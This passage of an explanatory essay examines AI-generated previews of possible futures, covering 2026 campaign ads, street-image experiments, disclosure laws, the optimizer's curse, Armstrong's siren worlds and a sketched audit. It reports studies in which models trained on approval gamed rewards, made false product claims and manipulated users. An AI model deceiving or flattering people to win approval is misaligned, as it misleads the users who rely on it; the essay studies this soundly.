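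Vromen defended the imagined Gaza as a "gazillion times better than what it is right now". Almost any rebuilt city would look better than a bombed one, so the imagined Gaza needs to be compared with other ways of rebuilding, including those in which Gaza's 2.2 million residents stay. None of the scenes that NBC10 Boston describes shows those residents leaving.

A more sober version had similar gaps. In January 2026 Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, presented artists' renderings of a "New Gaza" with skyscrapers, parks and sports facilities at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The National (2026) noted that he did not say what would happen to the Palestinians in the meantime. *Jared Kushner’s dream of a Gaza city full of new skyscrapers* (Frankel, 2026) contrasts the renderings with the 60 million tons of rubble in Gaza.

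### The 2026 midterms

AI had become an ordinary campaign tool by the November 2026 midterm elections. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to figures from Poynter's fact-checkers that Deck (2026) reported for Nieman Lab in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The multiple is so large because campaigns spent almost nothing on promoting such ads in 2024. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, puts spending on all campaign advertising at more than $10 billion, so AI ads made up less than 2% of the total.

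By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026). In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* had put the labelled share at 48%. Campaigns may have become less open, or the researchers better at spotting unlabelled ads. The researchers find some ads by searching for AI disclaimers, so the true share without one is probably higher than 70%.

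Little, if any, of this money can be shown to have paid for previews. The group's September release, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), gives no figure for ads that depict a future, and none of the counted ads that researchers or reporters describe clearly does so. In Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed his opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis. In Ohio, a Republican-backed ad portrayed the Democrat Sherrod Brown as a party guest who won't go home. Others put candidates beside unpopular figures from their own party, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). These ads invent scenes to make a point about an opponent. Some of the counted ads that haven't been described may well depict a future.

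The clearest preview from 2026 may not be included in the count. The Miami Herald article *‘The future’ of Florida campaigns has arrived, and it’s created by AI* describes a one-minute video set in 2028, with Byron Donalds as governor of Florida. Data centres have overrun the state, utility bills have soared, and Donalds has a struggling workman thrown out of his office. Jay Collins, his rival for the Republican nomination, then bursts in dressed as a superhero. A Collins supporter made the video and says he did not coordinate with the campaign. It drew over 70,000 views on X, and the article does not show that anyone paid to promote it.

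The video is deliberately absurd, but it concerns a real disagreement. Collins campaigned against data centres, while Donalds argued that companies could build them responsibly if they generated their own power and shielded households from the cost. But as a state senator, Collins had voted for legislation that included tax incentives for data centres, which a fair preview of Florida under Collins would have needed to address.

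### Streets without cars

Generated images can also make a policy look attractive. In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024) asked Americans about an imaginary transport bill that proposed more investment in public transport, better pavements, and dedicated bus and bike lanes on major roads. The researchers say they worded the bill to be ambitious and antagonistic because real proposals of this kind often divide people.

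They recruited 1,529 people online for the first experiment and analysed the answers of 1,486. After reading each proposal, everyone saw a photograph of a well-known American street, such as the I-35 highway in Austin, Texas. One randomly assigned group then read a short description of how the proposal would change the street, another saw a simple cartoon of the change, and the third saw a realistic image in which the AI system DALL·E 2 had redrawn the street. Participants then rated their support for the bill from 1 to 10. The last column gives the numbers of people that fit the published percentages.

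| What participants saw | Support, everyone | Support, Republicans | Republicans willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5.4 | 3.7 | 18 of 102 (17.6%) |
| Cartoon | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12 of 72 (16.7%) |
| AI image | 6.4 | 4.8 | 27 of 83 (32.5%) |

The AI images raised support by one point compared with the description, or about 0.32 standard deviations. The cartoons raised it by 0.6 points, so realism added only 0.4 points (*p* = 0.036), or about 0.13 standard deviations. This is slightly below the lower estimate from the research on vivid messages.

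Among Republicans, however, the cartoons had no effect, while the AI images raised support by more than a point and almost doubled the share willing to sign a petition. This is notable because Republicans are the group most opposed to such policies, but they still leaned against the bill on average, and the groups were small. A second experiment, with 1,600 people and new images from another generator, Stable Diffusion, repeated the overall finding. Republicans showed a similar pattern, but not all of the differences were statistically significant.

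Dubey told MIT Sloan that "maybe people just don't know how good it could be". In the second experiment, people who saw the AI images said they could picture the bill's effects more easily. They also expected it to improve their lives more (6.0 out of 10, compared with 5.2 with the description and 5.4 with the cartoon). If people underrate streets without cars, as they do life with a colostomy, the images may have corrected that error.

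The experiment had no benchmark for whether the gains participants expected were realistic, but it should be possible to find one. Some cities have already taken street space away from cars, and researchers could ask residents how their lives changed. If residents reported gains like those the participants expected, the images would have informed the participants. The survey would have to include people who drive to work and people who live on the side streets where the traffic went.

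It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. The first experiment took about two minutes, and participants rated the bill immediately after seeing the pictures. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that a real proposal might fare differently, and that saying you would sign a petition isn't the same as acting. Opponents of a real proposal could also generate an image of the same street with an ambulance stuck behind a bus.

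### Floods and fires close to home

Climate campaigners have used the technique to warn of what happens if governments do too little. In 2021, Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, launched a website called This Climate Does Not Exist, which adds flooding, fire or smog to a picture of the user's own home. Sasha Luccioni, who led the project, told WBUR (2021) that the team had trained the system on ordinary street scenes and on places hit by climate change. This training teaches a system what a flooded street looks like, but not which streets are likely to flood, so it could add equally convincing water to a house on a hill and a house by a river.

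The best recent test of generated disaster images gives little support to the hope behind such tools, which is that people will care more about climate change when it seems closer to them. According to AI World, Eppler (2026) found in three experiments with 2,580 people that highly realistic AI images of disasters did not raise support for climate action. The images made people more emotional but reduced their trust in whoever supplied the images, especially when viewers suspected or learned that AI had made them.

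Real photographs have had mixed effects. Rutgers describes a study by Lauren Feldman and colleagues in which news stories with photographs of flooded houses made Americans see flooding as more of a threat, while stories with maps of flood risk did not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to inform people, because a map, unlike a photograph of one flooded house, can show how the risk differs from place to place.

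Frightening pictures can also discourage people from learning more. *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases* (2022) reports an online experiment in which American homeowners saw an image of a burning house. The more their property was at risk, the more the image reduced their interest in information about that risk. Most of the wildfire professionals surveyed for the study had believed such images were more engaging.

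Pictures of pleasant streets raised support, while pictures of disasters didn't. One possible reason is that vivid messages have tended to work better on positive topics. Another is that a particular bill might deliver a better street, whereas no single policy will stop a flood. Disclosure may also explain the difference, because Dubey and colleagues did not tell participants that AI had made the street images. If Eppler's finding applies to streets too, a label could have removed some of the gain. Repeating the street experiment with a label on half of the images would be an inexpensive way to find out.

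### The two cases under the same test

The RNC made its video to frighten voters, and Dubey and colleagues made their images to win people over, but the same four questions apply to both.

| | RNC advertisement | Street images |
|---|---|---|
| Did viewers see a rival future? | No, only a second Biden term | Partly: they saw the street today, but not its future without the bill |
| Did costs appear? | It showed only harms, and no benefits | In the text of the bill, but apparently not in the pictures |
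| Did the outcome follow from the choice? | The video barely explained how | Partly: bus and bike lanes would follow, but a street without cars would not |
| Did viewers know who made it? | Yes, and a small label disclosed the AI | The researchers did not tell them about the AI |

The street images do better on the first three tests, though not by as much as their more pleasant subject might suggest. PetaPixel's *People Support Car Bans When Shown AI Images* (2024) reports that the bill would have cost $500 million and replaced half of all car lanes in the United States. If that figure is right, the project would have cost about $1.50 per American, so even the cost in the text was hardly realistic. The bill would also have left half of the car lanes in place, while Dubey and colleagues describe their images as "car-free".

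On the last test, the attack ad does better than the academic study. In the paper's acknowledgements, the researchers also thank Rethink35, a group that campaigns against widening I-35, for help with the images in the second experiment, but participants presumably didn't know about that help.

The street images would be much easier to fix than the election advertisements. Engineers can estimate how a new bus lane will affect journey times, and a city could show residents the street in ten years with and without the plan, on a quiet morning and in the rush hour, with the price beside each picture. Nobody could do the same for a presidential term. A president's effect on the chance of a war over Taiwan, for example, is a matter of opinion, so a preview can only illustrate that opinion.

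### Whether painted futures need a special rule

Political campaigns showed voters possible futures long before they had AI. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, recalls *Daisy*, a 1964 advertisement from President Lyndon Johnson's campaign in which a little girl picks the petals off a flower and then a nuclear bomb explodes. The advertisement implied that this could happen if Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, won. O'Shaughnessy said that the RNC could likewise have made its video without AI.

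Scott Brennen, who researches technology policy, told Michigan Public (2026) that if deception is the problem, it shouldn't matter whether it comes from AI, Photoshop or an actor. On this view, a special rule for AI is misdirected. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay on AI content from 2024 elections, found that half of the uses weren't deceptive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

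The effects also seem small. Alexander Coppock, a political scientist at Northwestern University, told Rahmanan that a single political ad shifts vote choice by an average of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points in experiments, and that ads that stir up stronger emotions are no more persuasive. A rule against inaccurate futures would also require an official to decide which warnings about a candidate were plausible, and that official might owe their job to the candidate.

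The strongest reply is that AI could make these futures personal, which would shield them from criticism, like a dementia film remade for each viewer. Everyone who watched *Daisy* saw the same film, but a campaign with an image generator could show one voter her own street under water and another his street full of soldiers, and its opponents couldn't answer the versions they never saw. In 2021, Mila's website was already showing people their own homes flooded, and Dubey and colleagues recommend AI because it can make realistic, personalised images on a large scale. Coppock's averages come from ordinary ads and may not apply to such images.

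This reply is about what campaigns might do next, since none of the 2026 ads described here worked this way. It also supports a rule narrower than a ban. Campaigns could be required to publish every version of an ad they send out, so that their opponents could respond to all of them. The rule could cover ads made with actors or Photoshop as well as AI, and no official would have to judge whether the future shown in an ad was plausible.

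### What the rules require

No federal law in the United States requires political ads to disclose the use of AI, more than three years after Clarke's bill. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that Democrats wanted to change this if they won Congress. Democrats won Congress in November.

The states have moved faster. In April 2023, Texas and California had laws against deepfakes of candidates, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated deepfakes are moving fast. Policymakers can't keep up* (2023). By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed some law that applied to AI-generated media in political ads, by the count in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. (Other counts are slightly lower.) The laws differ a good deal:

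- **Labels.** Most of these laws require a clear notice that the content is AI-generated. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have their own disclosure rules for political ads.
- **Bans.** Texas makes it a crime to publish a political deepfake within 30 days of an election, as PolitiFact explains.
- **Exemptions.** New York's law exempts satire and parody, according to 404 Media. Governor Kathy Hochul has proposed banning AI depictions of candidates in political ads for 90 days before an election.

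Enforcement is at an early stage. OPB (2026) reports that Oregon is investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary in 2026, broke the state's two-year-old disclosure law with videos he posted on social media. Brennen says research shows that voters typically don't notice disclaimers when they do appear, and the one in Paxton's Genesis ad came up only after 20 seconds. The experiments on labels and warnings suggest that even viewers who notice a label may not fully correct for it.

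A federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes in October 2024 and struck the law down in August 2025 on free-speech grounds. The case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, concerned a parody video of Kamala Harris. The law allowed parody only with a label, in type so large that the label would have filled that video's screen. The decision doesn't bind courts in other states.

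Many of these laws target deepfakes, which the Wesleyan Media Project defines as videos that depict someone doing or saying something they did not. A law limited to that definition would cover the scene of Talarico writing in his Bible, but not the RNC's scenes of Taiwan and San Francisco unless they also showed a real person.

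## When the most attractive preview is the one shown

A law against false depictions would also miss previews that mislead only because of how they were chosen. Suppose a system generates many previews of the same future and shows the user only the most attractive one. That preview will usually overstate how good the future would be, even if each preview was a fair attempt. This overstatement is called the selection effect, and it grows with the number of previews discarded.

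### The best of ten and the best of a hundred

Suppose the office worker's life as a nurse would really rate 6 out of 10, and a system generates ten previews of it. Each preview makes nursing look better or worse than 6 by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors are too high as often as too low, so seeing all ten would give her roughly the right idea.

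If she sees only the best-looking preview, she sees the one with the largest error in nursing's favour. Each preview has a 93.3% chance of looking no better than 7.5, but the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so the best one looks better than 7.5 about half the time. On average, the best of ten looks like 7.54 and the best of a hundred looks like 8.51, which overstate her life as a nurse by 1.54 and 2.51 standard deviations.

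These previews can all be accurate. One might show a quiet shift with a grateful patient and another a shift with two emergencies and no break, and real nurses have both. Showing only the most attractive preview overstates how pleasant the work is because it leaves out the other ninety-nine.

The arithmetic changes if she looks at one preview each of a hundred different careers, because some careers really would suit her better. Suppose their true ratings vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the error:

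1. How good a career looks is its true rating plus the error. When two quantities vary independently, their variances add, so the variance of the impressions is 1 + 1 = 2 and their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
2. The best of a hundred is still 2.51 standard deviations above average, but each is now worth 1.41 points. The winner looks 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55 points above average, or 9.55 out of 10.
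3. True quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that lead. The winning career is really about 1.77 points above average, or 7.77 out of 10.

| Number of previews | Equally good outcomes: overstatement by the best | Varying outcomes: how far above average the best looks | Varying outcomes: how far above average it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
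| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Looking at many careers helps her, since 7.77 is better than the 6 she would average by picking at random. But if she took the 9.55 at face value and rated her present life at 8, she would give it up for one that would probably be slightly worse.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem in business decisions in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that the option with the highest estimate should be expected to disappoint, even if the estimates are unbiased. Their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, has three equally good options and gives the 0.85 in the table. According to a 2026 blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, their solution is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the average and pulls noisier estimates harder. In the career example, the office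 worker would halve each career's apparent lead. When every preview shows the same option and she sees only the most attractive one, she would also need to know how many previews were discarded, which a log could record.

### Three ways the choosing happens

In the simplest case, users ask for another picture until one pleases them, as patients can before they take an AI image to a surgeon. Suppose they keep the first preview that looks at least one standard deviation better than a typical one. About 16% of previews do, so on average they need about six tries and keep a preview that overstates the outcome by about 1.53 standard deviations. Choosing the best of ten previews would overstate it by only slightly more, yet the users may feel they were just correcting a few bad pictures.

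Sellers can also let customers' clicks determine which image is shown. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a large shopping site with two generated images for each product. A "bandit" algorithm selected which one to display. Such an algorithm typically shows each version to some shoppers, then favours the one that gets more clicks. It needs no information about whether a picture is accurate, and the seller may not intend to mislead anyone.

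The third way is to train the image generator on approval or purchases. Developers collect votes or clicks, train a *reward model* to predict them, and adjust the generator so that its output scores higher. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a model that writes Facebook advertisements in this way. Much of the choosing happens before the user types anything, so even the first preview she sees is shaped by what pleased earlier users, and there may be no discarded versions to compare it with.

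Chen and colleagues also trained their generator on clicks. At first, advertising professionals judged that 84.2% of its backgrounds suited the product. After five rounds of training, the figure was 59.7%. A correction that rewarded relevance to the product kept it at 79.8%. The reward model could tell which of two images had attracted more clicks only 58.6% of the time, so even a weak predictor of approval can wear away a quality that nobody is rewarding. (An unsuitable background isn't necessarily a misleading one, and professionals checked the images before shoppers saw them.)

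Training on votes has a similar effect. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from two models. When they trained an image model on predicted votes alone, its predicted-vote score kept rising while the quality of its images levelled off and then fell. The images included more generic decoration and sometimes left out what the prompt had asked for. When they trained a second image model this way, an AI judge preferred its images to those of the original model only 27% of the time. Adding rewards for following the prompt raised this to 55%.

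*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that image reward models often put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp details and compositions centred on people. A generator trained to score well on them might show the office worker well lit and in the middle of the frame on any day of her career, including the wet Tuesday. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combining several reward models only partly solves such problems. The safeguards that Ban and colleagues added work better, but they compare the image with the prompt, and a prompt such as "Show me as a nurse" includes no information about how many nurses quit.

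### What training for approval does to accuracy

Accuracy is easier to measure in text than in pictures, so the clearest evidence comes from chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults on chatbots instructed to change people's minds about political issues. One experiment created the conditions for the selection effect at every turn of the conversation. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade the user most.

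With two openly available models, this procedure moved people's opinions a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. This small fall in accuracy came from choosing between drafts, without any instruction to mislead. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Selection alone can't explain that larger gap, because the models and prompts also differed.

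Chatbots persuaded people more when they made more factual claims, and the chatbots that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. The false claims don't seem to have made them more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. A preview system trained to persuade might likewise add more and more detail, some of it wrong, without anyone intending to deceive.

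In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested training for approval, which is different from persuasion. They trained one shopping chatbot on satisfaction ratings given straight after the conversation. They trained a second on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. Language models played the customers during training, but they then tested the chatbots with 200 people.

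| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (buyers who chose to return the item) | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that surveyed its users at the end of the conversation would have seen no problem. Preview makers who ask users whether they liked a preview can miss problems in the same way.

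The remedy is also a preview, since the rater judges the advice after seeing a simulated future. It works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. The outcome was also easy to simulate because the researchers had a table of each television's features, and no such table exists for a career that hasn't started.

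A third study supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than its abstract suggests. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful or misleading content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the other two, one model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of sales pitches.

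### Marketing worlds and siren worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an extreme case of this problem. An AI system designs whole future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. A human inspects the designs, and the world they approve becomes real. In Armstrong's first version, the system is secretly hostile, but its constraints force it to carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to present.

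The argument has four main premises:

1. A world is far too large and complicated for anyone to inspect fully. The judge has to rely on certain questions, measures and impressions, which Armstrong calls inspection criteria.
2. These criteria roughly match what the judge cares about, but not exactly.
3. The search covers an enormous number of worlds and returns the one that scores highest.
4. Past some point, looking good competes with being good. Happy people don't spend all day announcing that they are happy, so a world where everyone does might score higher than a truly happy one.

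If these hold, the winner will probably be what Armstrong calls a *marketing world*, which excels at whatever the judge inspects and may be terrible in every other respect, though nobody has hidden anything in it. A *siren world* is built to be irresistible while concealing something horrific. Armstrong adds that if siren worlds are possible, a wide enough search will eventually find one, even if nobody builds it.

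Armstrong's fourth premise goes well beyond what the selection effect implies. In the career example, the best-looking option was still better than average. A reader objected in the discussion below the essay that if the criteria are our best guess at what matters, the top-scoring world should still beat one picked at random, even if it isn't the best. Armstrong replied that if you want apples but your criteria count bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

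Either of them could be right, depending on how much previews can flatter. Suppose true career quality has a standard deviation of one point, the error in how good a career looks has a standard deviation of two, and the worst careers tend to get the most flattering previews (a correlation of −0.8). The variance of apparent quality is then 1 + 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, and its standard deviation is about 1.34. The best-looking of a hundred careers appears 2.51 × 1.34 ≈ 3.36 points above average. Each point of apparent quality goes with a third of a point *less* true quality, because (1 − 0.8 × 2) / 1.8 = −1/3, so the best-looking career is really about 1.12 points below average.

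Armstrong's fear is realistic only where the error varies more than true quality does. Otherwise, even a strong trade-off between the two wouldn't push the winner below average. The error may well vary that much in generated previews, since an image model can make almost any job look wonderful.

Other readers raised different objections:

- **Nobody can search through whole futures.** Armstrong answered that an AI might simulate the consequences of one choice and ask a human to glance at the result and approve it. This is the case closest to a preview.
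- **This is just overfitting**, in which a model matches its training data too closely and then fails on new cases. Armstrong agreed that the ideas are close, but said the main fault here is the wrong target, approval instead of goodness.
- **If we can't trust the AI, why ask it to explore futures at all?** Armstrong accepted this as another argument against using such systems.

### Searching less hard

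Armstrong's remedies all limit the search. One is to decide what would be acceptable and pick at random among the worlds that qualify. Another is to look at fewer worlds. In the discussion he supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a marketing or siren world. Searching 10¹⁰² random worlds would then turn up about a hundred acceptable ones and almost certainly no marketing or siren worlds. A reader suggested stopping at the first acceptable world, which Armstrong thought better than his own way of limiting the search. Finally, he suggested considering only realistic futures. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible worlds, which is probably too few to include a marketing world.

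Stopping at the first acceptable preview helps only if the user isn't too demanding. Someone who accepts the first preview that looks at least average needs two tries on average, and that preview overstates the outcome by 0.80 standard deviations, about half as much as for the pickier user above. Searching less also leads to worse choices when the previews contain real information. If the office worker picked one of the hundred careers at random, she would avoid disappointment but average 6 instead of 7.77. She would do better to look at all of them and halve each one's apparent lead over the average, provided she knew how noisy the previews were.

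Armstrong's first two premises hold for current preview systems. A preview shows a minute or two of a life that will last decades, and what people like in a picture is at best a rough guide to what they would like about a career. The third premise holds only in part. A user might compare ten images, far fewer than Armstrong had in mind. Training searches through many more, though still few by his standards. Ban and colleagues' main model generated 1,152 images at each training step, or about 170,000 over 150 steps.

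The biggest difference is that approving a preview doesn't make it come true. Armstrong assumed that the chosen world would be built exactly as designed, but the office worker who chooses nursing because of a scene of a sunny ward will get whatever nursing turns out to be like. This makes previews less dangerous in one way, because a horror hidden in the picture won't become real. The exceptions are cases where someone builds what the picture shows, such as clothes that go into production only after customers have bought them based on AI-generated pictures.

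Present preview systems can also cause trouble without a hostile designer, and none of these researchers set out to build a misleading system. The closest to a siren is the shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings. In one example, it told a customer that two televisions had a resolution that neither had, even though it had access to the true list of features. Training on approval was enough to produce this false claim without any instruction to lie.

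That matters for the remedies, because Armstrong considered his search among realistic futures safe only if none of the AIs that would shape those futures was aiming for the judge's approval. A generator trained on votes or clicks violates the equivalent condition for previews. A user who asks for a single preview and accepts it limits her own search, but the developer has already searched for previews that people approve of by training the generator.

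## How a preview system could be audited

A user who sees one preview can't tell how many others the system discarded, or what its developer trained it to achieve. An auditor could find out by running the system hundreds of times, showing its previews to volunteers and inspecting the developer's records. Nobody seems to have published such an audit, but researchers already use most of the methods it would need.

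One example is a system that shows people what life would be like if they retrained as nurses. An auditor could check five things: calibration, symmetry, pull, forecast accuracy and the company's records. Checking calibration and symmetry requires only access to the system, so an auditor could finish both in days. Measuring pull requires several hundred volunteers, and measuring forecast accuracy takes months. The results in this example are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

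### Calibration

The auditor asks the system for 400 previews of life five years after starting the nursing course. The requests should resemble those of ordinary users, with a mix of ages and backgrounds, and shouldn't ask for a happy ending. Two people who don't know the base rate then record whether each preview shows someone who is still nursing.

Suppose 392 of the 400 previews (98%) show the student still working as a nurse after five years, while 60% of real students are. The system overstates the chance by 38 percentage points. Luck can't explain such a gap, because 400 previews from a well-calibrated system would nearly always show between 55% and 65% still nursing.

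An overall match can hide errors. Suppose 80% of younger students and 40% of older students stay in nursing, and the two groups are the same size. A system that shows both groups staying in 60% of previews would match the overall rate, but it would make nursing look too risky to younger students and too safe to older ones. The auditor therefore has to repeat the comparison for every group that has its own records. The previews could also match the records on who stays but show every nurse rested and in flattering light, so it would help to count other outcomes, such as night shifts and back injuries.

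Users who each see only one preview won't learn the odds, even if the system is perfectly calibrated. The trial protocol *Evidence-Based Decision Aid for Patients With Parkinson Disease* describes a better design. One version of its decision aid will include patients' reports of good and poor results for both treatments, in proportions that match each treatment's actual success rate.

### When there are no base rates

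Some options have no past outcomes to compare a preview with. Nobody knows how often people thrive in a job that has existed for only a year, or what a president's second term would bring. The auditor can look for a similar group with records, such as people who entered other new professions, but the more that group differs from the user, the less its figures apply.

If no reasonable comparison exists, the auditor can't score the system on calibration but can check whether it discloses the lack of one. To do so, the system could show several outcomes, including poor ones, with a note that nobody knows how likely each is and an explanation of what the outcome depends on, such as whether the employer survives. Viewers may assume that three scenes have a one-in-three chance each, so the note would also have to explain that the number of scenes doesn't indicate how likely each one is.

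A spread like this is easy to rig. For example, the "poor" outcome in a career preview might be only a slightly smaller house. To catch that, the auditor could ask people who know the field to list what can go wrong, then count how many of those problems appear in the previews.

### Symmetry

To test for symmetry, the auditor swaps the options and checks whether the system treats them differently. Suppose users are choosing between nursing and staying in an office job. The auditor requests previews of both, sometimes as a user who leans towards nursing and sometimes as one who leans towards the office. Raters then score how attractive each preview makes that life look, from 0 to 10.

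| User's leaning | Nursing previews | Office previews | Nursing's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards nursing | 8.2 | 5.9 | +2.3 |
| Towards the office | 6.4 | 7.9 | −1.5 |

Nursing's average lead is (2.3 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.4 points, so the system slightly favours nursing overall. Its bias towards whichever option the user already prefers is a much bigger problem, at (2.3 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.9 points. An auditor who tested only undecided users would miss this bias. The same comparison works for a preview's length and its number of concrete details and drawbacks.

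Equal treatment isn't always fair, though, because a preview of a worse option ought to look worse. The prompts for the future-self system from 2025 made every path end happily, including currency trading, so the system would probably score well on symmetry. To test for bias despite this, the auditor can invent different pay, hours and drop-out rates for two careers, generate previews of both, then swap the facts but keep the names. If the previews of "nursing" stay warmer under both sets of facts, the warmth comes from the system.

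Symmetry also can't reveal an option that the system never mentions. If physiotherapy would suit many of these users better, balanced previews of nursing and office work will not help them find that out.

### Pull

Pull compares people who saw an option's preview with people who saw only the rival's. Measuring it requires an experiment. The auditor recruits 800 people who are considering the choice, gives them all the same plain facts about both options, and randomly assigns 200 to each of four groups.

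| What people received | Chose nursing |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 30% |
| Facts and a nursing preview | 42% |
| Facts and an office preview | 24% |
| Facts and both previews | 31% |

The nursing preview has a pull of 42 − 24 = 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. People who saw both previews chose much as they would have with the facts alone, so in this example most of the pull came from showing only one preview.

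Groups of 200 are about the minimum for a useful answer. Suppose a preview doubles the share choosing an option, from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196 people.

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 40 people per group, roughly the size used in the future-self trial, the same test would detect the rise only about one time in four. Smaller effects take far more people to detect, nearly 1,800 per group for a rise from 10% to 13%. A company with millions of users could easily run a test that large, but an outside auditor probably couldn't.

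The experiment would miss a delayed effect unless the auditor asked everyone again a week or so later. Volunteers also know that nothing happens when they tick "nursing", so their answers may shift more easily than their real applications would.

### Why pull alone can't convict

An auditor can't identify manipulation just by counting changes of mind, because good information changes minds too. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed financial and emotional decisions with either a neutral AI agent or one with a hidden motive. In the financial decisions, 31.7% of those who talked to the neutral agent switched to the best option. In the emotional decisions, manipulative agents produced harmful shifts in about 42% of cases, compared with 12.8% for the neutral agent. The researchers could tell good changes from bad ones because they had decided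 in advance which option was best, but nobody can do that for a real person choosing a career.

An auditor can look for two other signs. One is whether the preview moves people regardless of what they care about. Before showing anything, the auditor asks how much each person would mind working nights. Suppose half wouldn't mind and half would hate it, and the auditor tests two different nursing previews:

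| | Facts only | Preview of an ordinary night shift | Preview of graduation day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wouldn't mind nights | 35% choose nursing | 47% | 50% |
| Would hate nights | 25% choose nursing | 15% | 40% |
| Everyone | 30% choose nursing | 31% | 45% |

The night-shift preview barely changes the overall share, but it helps the two halves choose differently. The graduation-day preview adds 15 points in both halves, including among people who would hate the hours, as one would expect from a preview that pushes people toward a choice.

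It still isn't proof, because if most people underestimate what nurses earn, an accurate preview of payday might rightly attract people in both halves. Detecting a difference between the two halves also takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, or nearly 800 per group instead of 200.

The second sign is that a preview changes people's choices without improving their forecasts. If the payday preview informed people, their estimates of a nurse's pay should now be closer to the truth. If the graduation day preview changed their choices just as much but left their estimates of the hours, the pay and their own future satisfaction no more accurate, it is hard to see what they learned. A preview that shows both signs deserves much more suspicion than one that only has a large effect on choices.

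### Forecast accuracy

An auditor can check some of this within an hour by asking the viewer questions with known answers before and after the preview. For example, of every 100 people who start the course, how many are still nursing five years later, and how many nights a month do they work? The auditor should ask similar questions about the office job.

Predictions about feelings take longer to check. The auditor would record how satisfied people expect to be, then repeat the question in the same words six months after they start. Carlson and colleagues did much the same with medical students' happiness.

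Suppose people who saw only the facts predict an average satisfaction of 68 out of 100, those who also saw the preview predict 80, and both groups later report 62. The preview has tripled the average overestimate, from 6 points to 18. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, so the auditor should also compare the size of each person's error, ignoring its direction. If those sizes have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference between the groups' average sizes takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 5)² ≈ 250 people in each group.

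Only people who become nurses can report what nursing is like, and a preview can change who becomes one. If it scares off everyone who would have hated the job, the nurses who saw it will be happier than those who didn't, even if nobody's forecast has improved. A cleaner test would randomly show the preview to half of the people who have already accepted a place and start in a few months. That would measure the preview's effect on their forecasts, and a separate experiment with undecided people could measure its effect on choices.

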